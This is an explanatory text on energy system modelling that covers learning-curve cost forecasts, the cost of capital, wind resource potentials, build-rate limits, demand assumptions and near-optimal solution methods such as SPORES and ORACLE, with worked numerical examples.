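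Even a correct figure can mislead if the modeller misreads its unit. *Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025), a dataset drawn from 114 studies, had to multiply NREL's pre-2020 solar costs by 1.34. NREL had quoted them per kW of panels, while later studies quote costs per kW that the plant can deliver to the grid.

### Wright's law

Most published cost projections use some version of Wright's law. As Phenomenal World (2023) recounts, the aircraft engineer T.P. Wright observed in 1936 that the labour cost of an aeroplane fell by the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. In symbols,

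$$
c(z)=c_0\left(\frac{z}{z_0}\right)^{-\omega},\qquad \text{learning rate}=1-2^{-\omega}
$$

where $c$ is the unit cost, $z$ is cumulative output since the technology began, and $c_0$ and $z_0$ are their starting values. With $\omega=0.32$, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. The table starts from a solar farm at 500 dollars per kW and applies three learning rates.

| Cumulative output | 10% learning rate | 20% learning rate | 25% learning rate |
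|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 times today's | 450 | 400 | 375 |
| 4 times today's | 405 | 320 | 281 |
| 8 times today's | 365 | 256 | 211 |

This spread is realistic. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues compare two European studies. One assumes a learning rate of 25 per cent for solar panels, and the other assumes about 10 per cent in the short term, rising to about 20 per cent later.

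Doublings also take longer as a technology matures. If cumulative output grows by 25 per cent a year, a learning rate of 20 per cent makes the cost fall by about 7 per cent a year. If growth slows to 5 per cent, the cost falls by only 1.6 per cent a year. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, the main rival to Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. The two laws give the same forecast as long as output grows exponentially, so they are hard to tell apart using past data. Lafond and colleagues (2017) found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the errors of the two methods were highly correlated.

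### Way and colleagues' probabilistic forecasts

A learning curve on its own gives a single line with no margin of error. Way and colleagues added one by treating each year's change in cost as part trend and part chance:

$$
\log c_t-\log c_{t-1}=-\omega\,(\log z_t-\log z_{t-1})+u_t+\rho\,u_{t-1}
$$

The first term on the right is Wright's law. The second, $u_t$, is a random shock from a normal distribution whose width depends on how erratic the technology's costs were in the past. The last term carries over 19 per cent of the previous year's shock ($\rho=0.19$), since a bad year often affects the next. The method uses Monte Carlo sampling to draw many possible cost paths, allowing for error in the estimate of $\omega$.

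The method had already passed an unusually demanding test. In work that began with *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), researchers used the data available at past dates to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. The errors in about 6,000 such forecasts for 50 technologies were about as large as the theory predicted. However, the forecasts based on Wright's law also used actual later production. The test therefore shows that the method can forecast costs when future production is already known.

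Way and colleagues made assumptions about future deployment in three global scenarios. In the Fast Transition, solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) grow at close to their historical rates for another decade or more and replace fossil fuels by about 2050. In a slower transition, this happens by about 2070, and in the No Transition scenario the energy system stays much as it is. The team then calculated the total cost of each scenario for every sampled set of cost paths.

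The Fast Transition was cheaper than No Transition in about 80 per cent of the draws, whatever the discount rate. The expected saving up to 2070 was about 12 trillion dollars at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and 5 trillion at 5 per cent. In 2050, the Fast Transition's electricity grids cost 140 billion dollars a year more than No Transition's, but its total cost was lower, at 5.9 trillion dollars compared with 6.3 trillion. A scenario that relied mainly on nuclear power cost about 25 trillion dollars more than No Transition at the 1.4 per cent rate.

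The cost ranges behind these totals are wide. In the Fast Transition scenario, the 95 per cent range for solar electricity in 2050 runs from about 2 to 40 dollars per MWh. A modeller who enters only the median discards most of the information the method provides.

### Objections to the forecasts

The 80 per cent probability applies only to costs. Way and colleagues say that they do not forecast deployment, and that staying on the Fast Transition's growth path will probably need policy support. Their scenarios are also fixed in advance, so the model would keep adding solar even if it turned out expensive. In reality, people would switch to something cheaper, so the model probably makes the bad outcomes look worse than they would be.

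It is also unclear whether costs fall because companies build more, or companies build more because costs fall. If the second effect dominates, subsidising early deployment lowers costs by less than the curve implies. Way and colleagues concede that experience does not directly cause costs to drop. They use it because it tends to accompany research and effort, which do. They repeated the analysis with Moore's law, in which deployment has no influence on cost, and reached similar conclusions. The direction of causation therefore matters for estimating how much a subsidy would reduce costs, but the Fast Transition's advantage does not depend on it.

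A more damaging objection to the wind forecasts comes from one of the team's own members, J. Doyne Farmer. The 2022 forecasts set no minimum cost because the minimums in integrated assessment models had repeatedly proved too high. Four years later, Farmer and Baumgärtner split wind costs into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbines had become about 4 per cent cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs had not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If each part cost 600 dollars per kW, halving the turbine cost would lower the total by 25 per cent, halving it again would lower the new total by 17 per cent, and cheaper turbines alone could never bring the total below 600 dollars.

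On these trends, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect average wind costs of 43 dollars per MWh in 2050 and an eventual floor of about 35. A single learning curve for wind would not capture this slowdown in its cost decline. They expect solar to reach 8 dollars per MWh, or 12 to 15 if its growth slows and Wright's law holds.

Their floor should also be treated with some caution. *Renewable power generation costs 2025*, from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), puts the average for new onshore wind in 2025 at 33 dollars, which is already below that floor. IRENA gives larger projects more weight, and China built about three-quarters of that year's new wind capacity with turbines that cost about a third as much as Western ones. That probably accounts for much of the gap. A European modeller who used the IRENA average would be assuming Chinese prices.

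For newer technologies, analysts also have to decide what counts as experience. The two main types of electrolyser, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM), use different materials and factories. Suppose companies have built 10 gigawatts (GW) of each, and then build another 60 GW of alkaline electrolysers and no PEM ones. If analysts use one learning curve for both types, the total built quadruples, and a learning rate of 20 per cent makes both 36 per cent cheaper. With separate curves, alkaline electrolysers become 47 per cent cheaper and PEM ones no cheaper. Atouife and Jenkins show that choices like this one, or whether to assume that Chinese and Western manufacturers learn from each other, lead to very different projections even with the same learning rate.

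Where a technology has no cost history, analysts have to ask experts, whose forecasting record is poor. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) checked both kinds of forecast against 2019 costs for six energy technologies. Statistical models captured the actual cost much more often than expert surveys did, but both were too pessimistic about almost every technology. The team warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that six technologies are too few to show that models generally do better. Experts may be more useful if analysts ask them something easier. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be customised for each site, and analysts turn the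 ratings into a learning rate. When its developers tested the method on three technologies with known costs, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

### Costs since 2020

Costs have moved less smoothly since these forecasts. IRENA reports that the global average cost of new solar stayed at 44 dollars per MWh between 2024 and 2025. In the United States, it rose from 59 to 70 dollars in 2024, which PV Tech's *IRENA* attributes to slow permits, grid connection delays, and costs other than panels. IRENA (2026) describes solar and onshore wind costs as stabilising and expects them to fall more slowly up to 2035 than before.

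Battery costs have been more volatile. The installed cost of large four-hour batteries fell by nearly 30 per cent in 2025, according to IRENA. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose by 5 per cent in 2026, to 117 dollars per kWh. This was only the second increase since 2010, and packs still cost 92 per cent less than they did that year. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to soaring demand for storage and trade disruptions. Lu (2026) writes in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that prices of packs for stationary storage rose by 23 per cent, and that the average pack cost 88 dollars per kWh in China, 130 in Europe and 145 in North America. BloombergNEF, the research firm behind the pack prices, expects them to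 fall again in 2027.

None of this contradicts Way and colleagues' method, which allows for some bad years, but it makes the choice of starting year important. A modeller who took storage costs from 2025 would start from a much lower figure than one who used 2026 costs, and the difference would carry through to a 2050 projection.

The costs of technologies that compete with solar have also changed. A turbine shortage roughly doubled the capital cost of a new gas plant in the United States, according to North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*. A model that uses current solar prices but old gas-plant prices can still misjudge their relative costs.

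### The cost of capital

The interest rate in the earlier wind turbine example stands for the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders demand. It affects gas plants less, because much of their cost is fuel, so it can change which technology is cheapest. The yearly payment on each euro invested at interest rate $r$ over $n$ years is

$$
\text{capital recovery factor}=\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}
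$$

The next table applies this to the sample wind turbine from the PyPSA documentation and to two invented plants, with results in euros per MWh. The gas plant costs 900 euros per kW to build and 32 euros per MWh for fuel and upkeep, and runs for 5,000 hours a year over 25 years. The nuclear plant costs 4,500 euros per kW to build and 15 euros per MWh for fuel and upkeep, and runs 90 per cent of the time for 60 years.

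| Interest rate | Wind | Nuclear | Gas | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34 | 40 | 44 | Wind, nuclear, gas |
| 7% | 44 | 56 | 47 | Wind, gas, nuclear |
| 10% | 55 | 72 | 52 | Gas, wind, nuclear |

The plants are the same in every row. The table leaves out interest during construction, which would raise the nuclear figures further because reactors take many years to build.

Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the yearly payment on an investment ranged from 5 to 20 per cent of the amount invested, depending on the country. In 2022, differences in this payment accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in wind costs between countries and 25 per cent for solar, where sunshine and other influences on output mattered most. Yet many of the projections that Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues reviewed used arbitrary rates of return that ignored local risks. A single global rate makes wind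 and solar look too cheap in countries where investors demand high returns and too expensive where they accept low ones.

These rates are almost impossible to forecast. Capital became cheaper in most countries from the 1990s to 2020, and then interest rates rose sharply. Baumgärtner and Farmer hold bond yields at their current levels because they have no better forecast. *Regional impacts on decarbonisation under evolving financing conditions for energy technologies* instead uses a survey of experts, including central bankers, though all of them worked for European institutions.

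The discount rate in a model can also represent how much weight society should give to costs that fall on later generations. A government might reasonably choose a low rate for that purpose. If the modeller then uses the same rate as the cost of capital, the model treats wind farms and reactors as if investors would accept equally low returns.

### Where resource potentials come from

Analysts calculate wind potential by first excluding land where building turbines is impossible or prohibited, such as lakes, steep slopes, towns and nature reserves. They multiply the remaining area by the capacity that fits on a square kilometre, then use weather data to estimate how much electricity that capacity would produce.

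In a region of 45,000 square kilometres where 10 per cent of the land remains, 4,500 square kilometres can hold turbines. Turbines take wind from each other, so they must be spaced apart. With rotors 150 metres across, a spacing of eight rotor diameters in one direction and five in the other gives each turbine 0.9 square kilometres (1.2 by 0.75 kilometres). At 4.5 MW per turbine, that is 5 MW per square kilometre, or 22.5 GW in total. At 30 per cent of full output, the turbines would produce 59 TWh a year, close to the 60 TWh wind limit in the small example.

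Each step involves a choice, such as the minimum distance between turbines and houses. A 500-metre minimum excludes 0.8 square kilometres around an isolated farm, and a 1,000-metre minimum excludes 3.1. Where houses are scattered across the countryside, a stricter rule can therefore eliminate most of the sites. If the available land shrinks from 10 to 5 per cent of the region, the potential halves, which raised the total cost by 5.6 per cent in the small example.

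The potential also depends on the choice of turbine. With a 6 MW generator on the same rotor, it rises by a third to 30 GW. The energy rises by much less, because the rotor catches the same wind and the larger generator reaches full output less often. Two estimates in gigawatts can therefore differ a lot even when the usable energy is similar.

Solar panels need far less land, at roughly 100 MW per square kilometre, so the limit depends mostly on a political decision about how much farmland they may cover. One per cent of this region would hold 45 GW.

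No map shows what residents will accept, so some modellers prepare stricter and looser sets of exclusions. For example, *Planning for climate neutrality in the Nordic power sector* (Fejzic, Usher and colleagues, 2026) reports results from highRES, a European electricity model, using a medium level of social and environmental exclusions. Another model, Balmorel, divides sites into three grades from best to worst, so a higher potential also includes poorer sites.

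Published estimates of wind potential for the same region differ widely. *The future of European onshore wind energy potential* (Ryberg et al., 2019) puts Europe's onshore potential at 13.4 terawatts (TW, or thousand GW), while *How much wind power potential does Europe have?* (Enevoldsen et al., 2019) puts it at 52.5 TW, even after excluding 54 per cent of the land. Even the lower figure would yield about 34,000 TWh a year, many times Europe's electricity use, so the disagreement may hardly matter for a model of the whole continent. It does matter where the model reaches the limit on wind capacity, as it might for a densely populated country or one with strict planning rules. Some of the Nordic models do use up their wind potential.

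### Build-rate limits

A country may have enough land for 60 TWh of wind power but be unable to build the turbines in time. If the region in the example can add only 1 GW a year because it has too few cranes, grid connections and planning officers, it will have 15 GW after 15 years, producing 39 TWh. Permitting more land would not help, so the land limit has a shadow price of zero, and planners should look at what limits the build rate instead.

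Fejzic and colleagues report that highRES has far more land available for solar power than its limit on yearly construction allows it to use. LUT-ESTM, a model from a Finnish university, lets the share of renewable capacity rise by at most four percentage points a year, so a country that starts at 40 per cent needs at least 15 years to reach 100. Modellers base both limits on past construction, which is reasonable but can make the modelled future resemble the past.

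Way and colleagues argue that limits of this kind have been far too strict in integrated assessment models, and that they always err against new technologies. Construction keeps setting records. According to IRENA, the world added more than 690 GW of renewable capacity in 2025, about a fifth more than the year before. But a model with no limit at all would be worse. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then.

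It is hard to tell from the data when a technology's growth will slow. New technologies often follow an S-curve, with exponential growth that flattens as the market fills up. If two S-curves both start at 1 unit and initially grow by about 35 per cent a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 units and the other a ceiling of 400, they reach 4.3 and 4.4 units respectively after five years. Ordinary fluctuations would hide that difference. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, also finds biases in the standard ways of fitting such curves. A modeller should therefore at least test a tighter and a looser limit on the build rate, especially if the limit binds.

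### Energy demand in 2050

The amount of electricity needed for a service such as heating depends on the equipment. Energy statistics distinguish useful energy, such as the heat in a room or the motion of a car, from final energy, the fuel or electricity that the customer buys. The table below shows a region that needs 10 TWh of motion and 40 TWh of heat a year. The assumed efficiencies are 25 per cent for petrol engines, 80 per cent for electric cars, 50 per cent for hydrogen cars, 90 per cent for boilers and 70 per cent for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Heat pumps are assumed to deliver three units of heat per unit of electricity.

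| Equipment | Final energy (TWh) | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars and gas boilers | 84 | 0 |
| Electric cars and heat pumps | 26 | 26 |
| Electric cars and hydrogen boilers | 57 | 76 |
| Hydrogen cars and hydrogen boilers | 64 | 92 |

Electrification therefore cuts final energy by more than two-thirds while raising electricity demand. If the region uses hydrogen instead, it needs up to three and a half times as much electricity for the same comfort and mobility. The phrase "energy demand falls" alone could describe any of the last three rows. Better insulation would lower demand in all of them. Cutting the need for heat by a quarter would save about 3 TWh with heat pumps and 16 TWh with hydrogen boilers.

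Assumptions about growth widen this range. Way and colleagues assume that useful energy grows by 2 per cent a year, which amounts to 81 per cent over 30 years. They also test 1 and 3 per cent, which give increases of 35 and 143 per cent. *How has climate policy and technology affected the transformation*, from the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO, compares the scenarios in the 2014 and 2022 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the later scenarios without climate policy, modellers expected less economic growth and, with it, lower demand for energy.

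Industry makes national electricity demand especially uncertain because industrial demand can depend on a few companies. Making steel with hydrogen takes roughly 3.5 MWh of electricity per tonne, so a plant that produces 5 million tonnes a year needs about 17 TWh. One such plant would raise demand in the small example's region by a sixth. Exports also make demand uncertain. One of the scenarios for Norway in Fejzic and colleagues assumes expanding industry and large exports to Europe of hydrogen made from natural gas. If a country made the hydrogen from water instead, much of its electricity demand would depend on foreign customers.

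Moreover, one model's demand figure is sometimes another model's output. highRES takes its electricity demand from JRC-EU-TIMES, a model of the whole energy system that chooses by cost between options like those in the table. Any error in the assumed price of heat pumps or electrolysers therefore carries over into the demand that highRES treats as fixed. A sensitivity analysis that varied this demand by 10 per cent either way would not cover a switch from heat pumps to hydrogen.

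Data centres show how quickly a demand assumption can change. In its 2024 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA projected that they would add a little over 200 TWh to the world's yearly electricity demand between 2023 and 2030. Six months later, in April 2025, it projected an increase of about 530 TWh, from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, mainly because of artificial intelligence. Its cases for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 TWh.

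## Very different systems at almost the same cost

Even if every input were correct, other systems would cost almost as little as the cheapest one. In the small example, switching from solar to nuclear raises the annual cost by 1.5 per cent, from 5,400 to 5,480 million euros. No cost projection for 2050 is that accurate, but the solver returns only the cheaper mix, so readers don't see the alternative.

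A government may well prefer the other mix, for instance to keep solar parks off farmland, and few models include such preferences. A near-optimal solution is a system that meets every constraint and costs at most a stated percentage more than the cheapest one. This percentage is called the slack. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the optimisation literature of the 1970s.

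### Turning cost into a limit

The usual technique, modelling to generate alternatives, has two steps. Modellers first solve the ordinary problem and note the minimum cost, $C^*$. They then turn cost into a constraint and give the solver something else to minimise or maximise, such as the amount of nuclear power:

$$
C^*=\min_x\{\,c^\top x \;:\; Ax\le b\,\}
$$

$$
\min_x \text{ or } \max_x\ z_k(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax\le b,\quad c^\top x\le(1+\varepsilon)\,C^*
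$$

Here $x$ stands for all the unknowns, $c$ for their costs, $Ax\le b$ for the constraints of the original model and $\varepsilon$ for the slack. The quantity $z_k$ is the total capacity or output of technology $k$. Each technology needs two runs, one to minimise $z_k$ and one to maximise it.

With 5 per cent slack, the small example may cost 270 million euros more than the minimum, or 5,670 million in total. This gives the following ranges:

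| Technology | Cheapest mix (TWh) | Lowest within 5% (TWh) | Highest within 5% (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 60 | 33 | 60 |
| Solar with storage | 40 | 0 | 67 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Replacing a MWh of wind with solar costs 10 euros, so 270 million euros is enough to replace 27 TWh. That gives both the lowest wind and the highest solar figure. To maximise nuclear, the solver first replaces all the solar with nuclear, which costs 80 million euros. The remaining 190 million is enough to replace almost 16 TWh of wind at 12 euros per MWh.

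These extremes cannot all occur together. Solar reaches 67 TWh only if nuclear supplies nothing, and nuclear reaches 56 TWh only if there is no solar and wind supplies 44 TWh. However, every value within a single range is possible because the model is linear. The average of any two near-optimal systems also meets every constraint and stays within the budget. For example, averaging the two mixes above gives about 39 TWh of wind, 34 of solar and 28 of nuclear. A model that allows only whole reactors may have gaps in its ranges.

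This procedure keeps all inputs fixed, whereas sensitivity analysis varies them. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) therefore describes the two as complements. Near-optimal solutions partly make up for factors the equations leave out, such as public opposition to power lines.

### Ways of searching

The minimum and maximum for each technology give its possible range, but little information about the combinations in between. Other variants look for systems that differ as much as possible from those already found. One of the oldest, hop-skip-jump, adds a penalty point to a technology each time it appears in a solution, then minimises the total penalty.

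In the small example, the cheapest mix contains wind and solar, so both get a point. The next run minimises both within the budget and returns the mix with 56 TWh of nuclear. Wind now has two points and the others one each, so the third run minimises wind. The fourth run returns the nuclear-heavy mix again, and the search alternates between these two mixes for several more runs. It misses the mix of 60 TWh of wind and 40 TWh of nuclear, which is much cheaper than either.

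One variant maximises the sum of the differences from all earlier solutions. Another gives each technology a random weight in every run. The random-weight method would find all the corners of the near-optimal set if it ran forever, but modellers cannot tell how much it has missed when they stop.

*Policy Decision Support for Renewables Deployment through Spatially Explicit Practically Optimal Alternatives* (Lombardi, Pickering and colleagues, 2020) added geography with a method called SPORES, which penalises each technology in each place in proportion to how much of the local potential earlier solutions used. If one solution fills Sardinia with wind turbines, the next avoids wind in Sardinia but may still build it in Sicily. This matters to the people who live in those places, although the national totals may hardly change.

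Two newer methods are designed to map the whole near-optimal set. In the small example, this set is a four-sided shape with a different mix at each corner. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) introduced one of these methods, *modelling all alternatives*. The method draws a shape around the solutions found so far and searches outwards from each side. Starting from the three mixes that hop-skip-jump found, it would soon reach the fourth corner.

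*ORACLE* (2025) also maintains an outer shape that is guaranteed to contain the whole set. The true set lies between the two shapes, so the distance between them limits how much the search can have missed. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) made this practical for longer searches. In a European electricity model, choosing where to search next took the original method more than eight hours by its 94th round, while the new method never took more than seven seconds in 247 rounds.

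| Method | Where it searches next | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | The lowest and highest value of each technology | At the end of the list |
| Hop-skip-jump | Away from technologies already used | When the modeller decides |
| Random directions | Wherever random weights point | When the modeller decides |
| SPORES | Away from technologies in places already used | When the modeller decides |
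| Modelling all alternatives | Outwards from each side of the known shape | When the shape hardly grows |
| ORACLE and G-ORACLE | Where the two shapes are furthest apart | When the gap is below a chosen tolerance |

The guarantee in the last row covers only the totals the modeller tracks. In Hajikazemi and Steinke's test, these were the capacities of eight technologies. *What is redundant and what is not* (2023) concludes that no realistic amount of computing could find every combination of technologies and places in a modern energy model. Modelling all alternatives becomes impractical beyond about ten totals. Modellers must therefore choose between a complete map of a few totals and an incomplete sample with geographical detail.

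### What proved replaceable

In *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022) extended SPORES from electricity to the whole European energy system. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier studies. The entries for Neumann and Brown are for a system without emissions.

| Study | Slack | Near-optimal solutions | Replaceable | Necessary |
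|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann and Brown (2019): European electricity, 100 regions | 0.5 to 10% | 1,968 | Onshore wind at 4%, offshore wind at 7.5%, solar at 10%; batteries | One kind of wind or the other, some hydrogen storage, some new power lines |
| Lombardi and colleagues: Italian electricity, 20 regions | 5, 10 and 20% | 178 for each set of assumptions | Batteries, offshore wind and gas made from electricity at 5%; bioenergy at 10% | Solar |
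| Pickering and colleagues: all energy in Europe, 98 regions | 10%, with tests at 5 and 15% | 441 | Biofuels, almost all storage, most electric heating | Much more wind and solar overall; at least 53% electric road transport |

Neumann and Brown could raise or lower onshore wind by about 200 GW with a slack of only 0.5 per cent. With a slack of 5 per cent and a target of cutting emissions by 95 per cent, they found that any one country could give up any one generation or storage technology. Its neighbours would make up the difference, so the finding does not mean that all countries could do so at once.

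A technology that can be replaced may still be important. In Lombardi and colleagues' model, avoiding 4 GW of new bioenergy at 10 per cent slack required 36 to 45 GW of additional renewable capacity and about 6 GW of storage, because bioenergy plants can run when there is little wind or sun. The location of wind capacity was easier to change. Sardinia had 19.5 per cent of Italy's wind capacity in the cheapest system, but one alternative kept it at today's 9.1 per cent. That alternative needed less than a third as much new transmission as the cheapest system but had 86 per cent more offshore wind.

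Which technologies are necessary depends on the region and on the model's scope. Solar was necessary in Italy but not in Europe as a whole, which has windier places. Hydrogen storage was necessary in Neumann and Brown's electricity model, while Pickering and colleagues, who modelled all energy, could almost do without storage. A model of all energy has other ways to cope with calm weather, such as charging cars at a different time or making synthetic fuel when the wind blows. Neumann and Brown also left out nuclear power, so we cannot tell from their results whether a European system with new reactors would still need so much wind.

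### Ranges that survive different costs

A rise in the solar cost from 60 to 63 euros per MWh removes all solar from the cheapest mix, but the near-optimal ranges change much less:

| Technology | Range if solar costs 60 euros (TWh) | Range if solar costs 63 euros (TWh) | Common to both (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 33–60 | 37–60 | 37–60 |
| Solar with storage | 0–67 | 0–58 | 0–58 |
| Nuclear | 0–56 | 0–63 | 0–56 |

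Neumann and Brown did this on a large scale in the study whose sensitivity analysis ranked onshore wind as the main influence on cost. For each sampled cost combination, they ran the model 101 times, once for the cheapest system and 100 times for alternatives at slacks of up to 8 per cent. They then counted how often a given capacity fell within the near-optimal range.

When total costs could be up to 8 per cent above the minimum, solar capacity could be anywhere between 100 and 1,000 GW for at least 90 per cent of the cost combinations. Grid expansion could range from 30 per cent to a tripling of today's capacity. Leaving out offshore wind usually raised total costs by no more than 4 per cent. By contrast, systems with less than 600 GW of wind were rarely near-optimal, and only the quarter of cost combinations with exceptionally cheap batteries allowed a system without long-term storage.

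In these ranges, a solar capacity counts as near-optimal if some suitable system can be built around it, and that system may differ for each cost combination. Planners have to decide on much of the system before they know the costs, so a complete plan fixed today would probably stay within the 8 per cent limit less often.

Whether onshore wind is replaceable can also depend on costs. In the 2019 study, a slack of 4 per cent was enough to avoid it. In the later study, few cost combinations made it avoidable even with a slack of 8 per cent. Relative costs probably explain much of the difference. Offshore wind cost at least 42 per cent more per kW than onshore wind in the earlier study, compared with about 69 per cent more at the midpoints of the later study's cost ranges.

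### How much slack to allow

No theory gives the right slack, and the choice matters a great deal. These are the ranges in the small example:

| Slack | Extra cost (million euros) | Wind (TWh) | Solar (TWh) | Nuclear (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 55–60 | 13–45 | 0–27 |
| 5% | 270 | 33–60 | 0–67 | 0–56 |
| 10% | 540 | 6–60 | 0–94 | 0–78 |

The first 1 per cent of extra cost adds 27 TWh of nuclear because it covers the cheapest swap, from solar to nuclear. Once nuclear has replaced all the solar, each further per cent adds only 4.5 TWh. Neumann and Brown used this kind of flattening to justify their limit of 8 per cent, since most of their ranges were widening only slowly by then, but they still call the choice discretionary.

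Lombardi and colleagues instead considered how much extra people might pay. They cite evidence that policymakers accept cost increases of up to 30 per cent, and chose 10 per cent to be more cautious. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) also uses 10 per cent. A slack could also reflect how much more real systems have cost than the cheapest one. Trutnevyte's British hindcast used near-optimal solutions that cost up to 23 per cent more than the minimum.

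Neumann and Brown's emission-free system cost 246 billion euros a year, so a slack of 10 per cent allows about 25 billion euros of extra spending a year. The amount a given percentage allows also depends on what the model includes. If the small example included another 5,400 million euros a year for cars and boilers that are the same in every mix, a slack of 5 per cent would be worth 540 million euros. Wind could then fall to 6 TWh instead of 33, although the electricity system would be unchanged. Comparing the slack of an electricity model with that of a whole-energy model is therefore misleading unless the amounts in euros are also given.

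It is often more useful to report the slack at which a technology becomes dispensable. In the small example, this is 1.5 per cent for solar and 11.1 per cent for wind. Readers can then see how much avoiding each technology would add to the cost and decide whether the extra cost is worthwhile.

### Why the solutions are not votes

The number of near-optimal systems that contain a lot of wind mostly reflects how the modellers searched, so 300 out of 400 does not mean that a lot of wind is 75 per cent likely. Pickering and colleagues produced 308 of their 441 designs by minimising some technology, and they warn that the set is not a statistical distribution. Minimising or maximising a technology produces systems at the edges of the near-optimal set, so moderate systems are scarce in the results even where many exist.

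Mixes at the edges also tend to use up the whole budget. In the small example, the mix with the least wind and the mix with the most nuclear both cost the full 5 per cent extra. An even split between wind and solar costs only 1.9 per cent extra, but no minimum or maximum run is designed to find it.

Correlations between technologies have the same problem. In Neumann and Brown's 2019 results, two types of gas turbine rise and fall together partly because the search treated them as one group. The method "modelling all alternatives" reduces this bias by finding the boundary of the shape and then sampling its inside. Even then, the share of samples with a lot of wind measures how much of the shape they occupy, and can't be used to predict what governments or investors will choose.

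### When two studies really disagree

Near-optimal solutions provide a test for comparing studies. Suppose one study recommends the cheapest mix in the small example, with 60 TWh of wind and 40 of solar, and another recommends 60 TWh of wind and 40 of nuclear. The first team can enter the second mix in its own model, where it costs 5,480 million euros. That is well within a slack of 5 per cent, so the second mix is affordable in both models.

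Two models that produce different mixes conflict only if neither mix is near-optimal in the other model under comparable inputs. If either mix is, its cost is close to the minimum in both models. Teams have to calculate whether a mix is near-optimal in the other model. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) points out that a system that is optimal under one set of inputs may not be near-optimal under another.

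A reader can reject a mix if one of its figures is outside the published range for that technology, but cannot accept it just because all of them are inside. For example, a mix of 35 TWh of wind, 10 of solar and 55 of nuclear lies within all three of the 5 per cent ranges but costs 5,760 million euros, which is 6.7 per cent above the minimum.

The inputs must be comparable because many apparent conflicts come from differences in data. Suppose a third study allows only 30 TWh of wind and so recommends 30 TWh of wind and 70 TWh of solar. In the first model, this mix costs 5.6 per cent more than the minimum, just outside a slack of 5 per cent. The first mix breaks the third study's wind limit. The two studies therefore fail the test in both directions, but only because they assume different amounts of land for turbines. With the same wind potential, they would recommend the same mix. If two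 mixes still fail with the same inputs, the cause must lie in the models, for instance in how they represent time or trade. The result also depends on the slack, and with a large enough one hardly any two studies would conflict.

Pickering and colleagues apply similar reasoning to published plans for Europe. In one, by Bogdanov and colleagues, wind supplies 32 per cent of electricity and solar 62 per cent. In another, by Pleßmann and Blechinger, wind supplies 63 per cent and solar 20 per cent. Pickering and colleagues find designs with each of these mixes that cost at most 10 per cent more than their cheapest design, and conclude that both studies are right, in that both systems are possible. This is good evidence that the choice between wind and solar is fairly open, but it is weaker than a full test, because two systems with the same shares of wind and solar can still differ in storage,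 power lines and cost.

### Do wide ranges help planners?

Knowing that nuclear could supply anything from nothing to 56 per cent of electricity gives a planner little help in deciding how much to build, but such ranges can rule some options out. In the small example, every system within 5 per cent of the minimum cost has at least 33 TWh of wind, so building that much is a safe start. A single cheapest plan is more specific, but its precision is false if an equally good plan would leave out half of what it includes.

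The ranges also narrow quickly once someone makes a decision. If the government settles on 40 TWh of wind, solar must supply between 25 and 60 TWh and nuclear at most 35. If it then rules out nuclear, solar must supply exactly 60. Pickering and colleagues found that using little biofuel means heating most buildings with electricity and charging cars when power is plentiful. They scored each design on nine measures, such as storage, biofuel use and imports between countries, and no design came close to the best score on more than four. Of Lombardi and colleagues' 178 Italian systems at 10 per cent slack, only 22 both spread wind more evenly than the cheapest system and made reasonable use of every major power line.

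This reply works only if the modellers explored the options that people care about. *Open Models Are Not Enough* (Lombardi, Süsser and colleagues, 2025) argues that modellers usually show a tiny subset of the possible systems and should choose that subset with the people affected. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (2024) tries this for Portugal. It produced 260 designs, about 70 per cent of them by combining the search for variety with a specific aim, such as using a lot or very little of one technology. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) links the search to multi-criteria decision analysis, which covers methods for weighing aims that have no common unit.

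A near-optimal system may need subsidies to get built. In the small example, nuclear loses 2 euros per MWh at the market price, so a government that wants 40 TWh of it would have to cover a loss of 80 million euros a year. Some options may also be impossible to build in time. The European and Italian studies above each describe a single future year and leave out the steps leading to it. Pickering and colleagues estimate that their designs would require Europe's wind and solar output to grow by 681 to 932 TWh a year at the fastest point, compared with a previous record of 66 TWh.

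## How the treatment of time shapes a multi-decade result

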